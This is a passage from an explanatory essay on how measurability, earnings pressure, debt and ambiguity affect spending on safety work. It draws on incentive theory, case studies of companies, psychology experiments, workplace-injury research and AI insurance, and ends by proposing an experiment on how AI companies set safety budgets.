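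B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ describes how much each makes the other more tiring. r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The term the employer subtracts from B₁ is the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus drives out.

Suppose an engineer on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week building features and 20 testing their safety. Another hour on features is worth $100 to the company, and another hour of testing is worth $60. Working *a* extra hours on features and *b* extra hours on testing costs the engineer 5*a*² + 5*b*² + 6*ab* dollars in effort. The company measures feature work exactly.

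| Bonus per hour | Hours on features | Hours on testing | Net gain over a fixed salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | $0 |
| $100 for features | 35.6 | 10.6 | $219 |
| $64 for features (the formula's answer) | 30 | 14 | $320 |
| $100 for features and $60 for testing, if the company can measure both | 30 | 20 | $500 |

The last two rows show the effect of measurability alone. In both, the company values testing at $60 an hour and gets 30 hours of feature work, but it gets six fewer hours of testing when it can't measure them.

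If testing were worth about $167 an hour or more, the company should pay no bonus for features. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed salary is best when the unmeasured work is essential and the employee can shift effort freely between tasks, because any bonus for the measured task then leads the employee to stop doing the unmeasured work.

The gap is larger when testing also prevents harm to people outside the company. If each hour of testing prevented $100 of such harm, the bonus that would be best for society would be only $4, but the company would still pay $64. Better measurement would let the company reward testing, but only at $60 an hour rather than the $160 it would be worth to everyone.

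This is a theory of how people divide their effort, so it applies to budgets only indirectly. An owner who believed the estimates in the fraud example would have no reason to favor either team. The problem arises when the managers who divide the money are paid or promoted for measured results, as Microsoft's product managers were for new features.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies that companies already use. The first is to put hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong rewards for other work can't draw effort away from them. This is a reason to have a safety team, but the team still needs engineers and compute from managers whose own work is easier to measure. The second is to restrict the activities that compete with a task the employer can't reward, for instance by forbidding a launch before the tests are finished.

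Companies also seem to weaken bonuses when strong ones might lead managers to neglect other goals. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where the managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales. A manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value because, unlike a franchisee, the manager doesn't own it. So a company that knows about the problem may correct for some of it, but the model can't show how much remains.

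### Why prevention loses time under pressure

Repenning and Sterman describe how prevention can be neglected even when everyone agrees it is worthwhile. They drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulations of what they saw. In their account, a company's output depends on how long people work and on the capability of the process they use. Maintenance, training and fixing the causes of defects build capability, which slowly decays without them.

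When output falls short of its target, people can skip prevention work and produce more immediately. Capability takes time to decline, so the company gets what Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period" before performance falls below where it started. Managers then demand more output, which leaves people even less time for prevention, a cycle Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. When people put time back into prevention, output drops first and improves later. The delay is a few months for simple machinery but can be several years for product development.

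Managers can easily overestimate how well pressure works. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers push for more output and get the equivalent of six extra hours of work per person each week. Two of the hours come from shorter breaks and less wasted time, and four from cutting training and improvement. Managers who can't see those cuts conclude that pressure worked three times as well as it did. Workers often hide the cuts to avoid trouble. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be discovered first.

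Promotions can make the habit permanent. Companies in the trap rewarded people for rescuing failing projects, which gave people who prevented failures no rescue to be rewarded for. Some of the rescuers rose to senior posts and favored others like themselves.

An AI team that skips two weeks of testing launches two weeks earlier and may see no harm for a year. The case studies are better evidence that delayed benefits discourage prevention than that uncertain benefits do. Factories counted their defects, and some still didn't stop the line to fix the cause. The studies also don't compare these cases with prevention whose benefits were equally delayed but easier to estimate.

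### Numbers against words

The closest test of the effect of measurability itself comes from psychology. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments in which more than 23,000 participants chose between options that were each better in a different respect. The researchers randomly varied which respect they described with numbers and which with words or pictures.

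In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined being managers choosing which of two software engineers to promote. One engineer was more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. Participants could see the percentage each phrase stood for, such as 95 percent for "almost certain", so every group had the same information.

| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
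|---|---|
| Chance of advancing only | 44.2 percent |
| Neither | 32.7 percent |
| Both | 27.9 percent |
| Chance of staying only | 21.8 percent |

Changing which quality was expressed as a number moved the result by 22 percentage points. People found numbers easier to compare, and the effect weakened when the numbers were awkward, such as 23 out of 92 instead of 25 out of 100. The effect also appeared when participants had money at stake. In a hiring task, they earned 6 percent less when the less useful of two test scores was the one shown as a number.

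A product team that forecasts $3 million in sales may have the same advantage over a safety team that describes a serious risk in words. If so, a safety team that can only place a risk between 0.5 and 3.5 percent could probably reduce its disadvantage by giving that range. Chang and colleagues found that a range, such as a restaurant price of $25 to $45, attracted people much as a single figure did. For people who can't give a number at all, the researchers advise stressing how large the matter is, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

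These experiments show that the form of the information matters, but the words and numbers conveyed the same facts, so they don't show what managers do when the information is uncertain. A safety team usually uses words because it doesn't know the number. Most participants also had no budget to manage. A finance department that reviews requests every quarter may be better at noticing what the numbers leave out, or even more inclined to ignore it.

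### Earnings targets and injuries at work

Research on workplace accidents, which comes closer to real budgets, starts from the pressure on companies to meet profit targets. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with others. Eighty percent of those surveyed said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, if it were about to miss its earnings target. Fifty-five percent said it would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90 and 72 percent.

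The executives also considered a project with a 16 percent return at a company whose cost of capital was 12 percent. On average, they put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent if the company would still meet analysts' earnings forecast, and at 59 percent if the project would make it miss by ten cents a share. The return was known and identical in both cases, so a high measured return doesn't protect a project from short-term pressure. However, the question was hypothetical, and only about a tenth of the people the researchers approached responded.

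Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether the same pressure affects injuries. They combined US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2011 with company accounts, which gave them more than 35,000 yearly records of individual workplaces at 868 companies. They looked for companies that met analysts' earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents a share, since these were the most likely to have strained to reach the target.

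Injury rates at these companies were 5 to 15 percent higher than at the others, depending on the analysis, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median was 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 at the others. Injuries rose where employees produced more and where companies had made unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Companies don't report safety spending separately, so the researchers, Caskey and Ozel, inferred it from discretionary spending.

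The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raise insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel's summary of their study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that each of these factors makes the cost of an injury harder for managers to overlook. Each also makes injuries more expensive for the company, so the pattern fits the theory that managers neglect costs they can't see, but also the simpler theory that they neglect injuries when the company doesn't have to pay for them.

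### Debt, cash and the price of metal

A shortage of money can have the same effect as an earnings target. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) followed 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (22 percentage points of its assets), injuries at its workplaces rose by 5.6 percent the next year, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. Future debt didn't predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt.

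Companies with a lot of debt may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had:

- In 2004, the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In the financial crisis, companies whose debts happened to fall due in 2008 had trouble replacing them.
- Changes in oil prices enriched or squeezed companies that produced oil and also owned unrelated workplaces.

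The researchers compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Across the three events, their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would cut injuries by 8 to 12 percent. The oil evidence comes from only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, but an alternative explanation would have to account for the same pattern in all three events.

Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that because serious accidents are rare, the benefits of safety spending are hard to quantify and to justify to investors. AI safety teams make a very similar complaint. But Cohn and Wardlaw's data don't test this interpretation. A company short of cash would also cut safety spending with perfectly measurable benefits if those benefits came too late to help pay this year's bills.

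They also found that a company's market value was 6.1 percent lower for each additional standard deviation in its injury rate. If injuries caused even part of that difference, some of the cuts probably hurt shareholders as well as workers.

More money doesn't always mean more safety, because slowing down also means giving up more profit when business is good. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injuries and safety violations in US metal mines increased when metal prices rose. Each hour a mine spent on safety then meant losing more valuable production. Injuries fell when mines got more cash without production becoming more profitable. A company like Anthropic, with plenty of cash and customers waiting to use its chips, looks more like a mine during a price boom than a company deep in debt.

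Attention from investors can even help safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly where internal governance is weak or unions are scarce. Analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers, but analysts may also notice when safety gets worse. They can track injuries because companies have to record them, but they would find it much harder to notice that an AI company had cut its research on deceptive models.

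All these studies concern a harm that governments count, which makes them good evidence that companies put profit targets and production ahead of safety. They can't show whether companies do this more when safety is hard to measure. To test that, researchers would need to compare cuts to accident prevention with cuts to something less measurable at the same companies, such as preparation for a rare explosion.

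### When uncertainty attracts money

Uncertainty can also make people spend more. People tend to dislike unknown probabilities, which is called ambiguity aversion. The classic demonstration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning color is red or black.

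A company already has its ambiguous risks, so a manager who dislikes ambiguity may pay extra to get rid of them. In the example that began this section, the chance of an incident averages 2 percent but could be as high as 3.5 percent. A manager who plans for the worst case would value halving that chance at $875,000, while one who uses the average would value it at $500,000. The hard-to-estimate risk would then get more money than the fraud.

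Ambiguity about how well the remedy works has the opposite effect. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is 2 percent, but the team's research might eliminate it or achieve nothing, and on average would halve it. The same cautious manager plans for the research to fail and refuses the request. The effect therefore depends on whether the risk or the remedy is uncertain. Aversion to ambiguity may help a team that tests for known dangers get funding but hurt a team doing exploratory alignment research.

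Experiments with professionals support the first half of this argument. In the early 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and Jacqueline Meszaros asked insurance underwriters to price several risks, and the underwriters wanted higher premiums when the probability or size of the loss was uncertain. But a manager whose company already runs a risk can't turn it down as an underwriter can, and can only reduce it or live with it. Managers may also find it easier to do nothing about a vague risk than underwriters find it to insure one.

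Vivid risks can also attract more than their share of funding. In a 1993 study by Eric Johnson and colleagues, people offered to pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, which would also cover terrorism. An AI catastrophe is easy to picture but very hard to estimate. If a board has just read about an escaped model, a team working on that danger may get money more easily than a team that measures ordinary errors in a chatbot.

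Low spending can also be the right choice, as it is in the Gordon–Loeb model for risks that money barely reduces. Many hard-to-measure risks may be like this, since researchers who don't understand a danger will have trouble both estimating it and preventing it. If we compared budgets without accounting for this, we would mistake sensible refusals to spend for bias. But a company may need to pay for a first experiment to find out whether spending would reduce a particular risk.

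### What insurers will cover

Insurers specialize in estimating losses, so the AI policies they sell give some idea of which risks they think they can price. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies from the start-up Armilla that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. A policy might cover a chatbot whose rate of correct answers fell from 95 to 85 percent. The insurer can test the tool before selling the policy and again after a claim.

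The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude them. Since January 2026, Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to much of the US industry, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

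The difficulty of measuring AI losses only partly explains these exclusions. Weak data already trouble cyber insurers, but insurers also worry that one AI failure could lead to many claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. An insurer could know the exact probability of such a failure and still refuse to cover it.

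Insurance could raise or lower safety budgets. A company that can't insure a risk bears any loss itself, so it has a stronger reason to prevent one. But when a company can buy insurance, someone outside the safety team puts a price on the risk. If an insurer would take $300,000 off the premium in return for tests that cost $200,000, the finance department can check the team's business case without estimating any probabilities. Teams that work on uninsurable risks can't make that case. If measurability matters much, their budgets should grow more slowly than those of teams whose work lowers a premium, even when the expected losses are similar.

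### How to test the claim on AI budgets

None of these studies examined the budgets of AI safety teams. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Researchers would recruit people who approve spending at AI companies and ask each to divide $10 million among the same product proposals and one safety request. The request would always cost $400,000 and remove an average of $500,000 in expected losses to the company, but participants would see different versions at random:

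- The risk falls from 2 percent to 1 percent.
- The risk is somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 percent, 2 percent on average, and the program halves it.
- The risk is 2 percent, and the program removes anywhere from none to all of it, half on average.
- The risk falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, but the request describes this in words, with a key that gives the numbers.

If the second version got less money than the first, uncertainty about the danger would be reducing the team's funding. The third would show the effect of uncertainty about the remedy, and the fourth the effect of leaving out the numbers. The researchers could also vary how much of the harm falls on outsiders, to see whether that matters more than any of these three factors. The participants should be real budget holders, because they know what happens to a manager who misses a revenue target.

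People may still be more generous with imaginary money, so the next step would be a trial on real requests. Analysts inside several companies would estimate the expected benefit of every safety request. Managers would see the estimates for a randomly chosen half of the requests and decide on the rest as they do now. The trial would need about 340 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in approval from 45 to 60 percent.

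Few companies handle enough safety requests in a year for such a trial, so several would have to pool their results. The analysts should also see the ideas that teams dropped before applying, which may include the hardest to measure. The trial would have to count the money granted as well as the approvals, because managers might approve more requests that include a number but give each one less.
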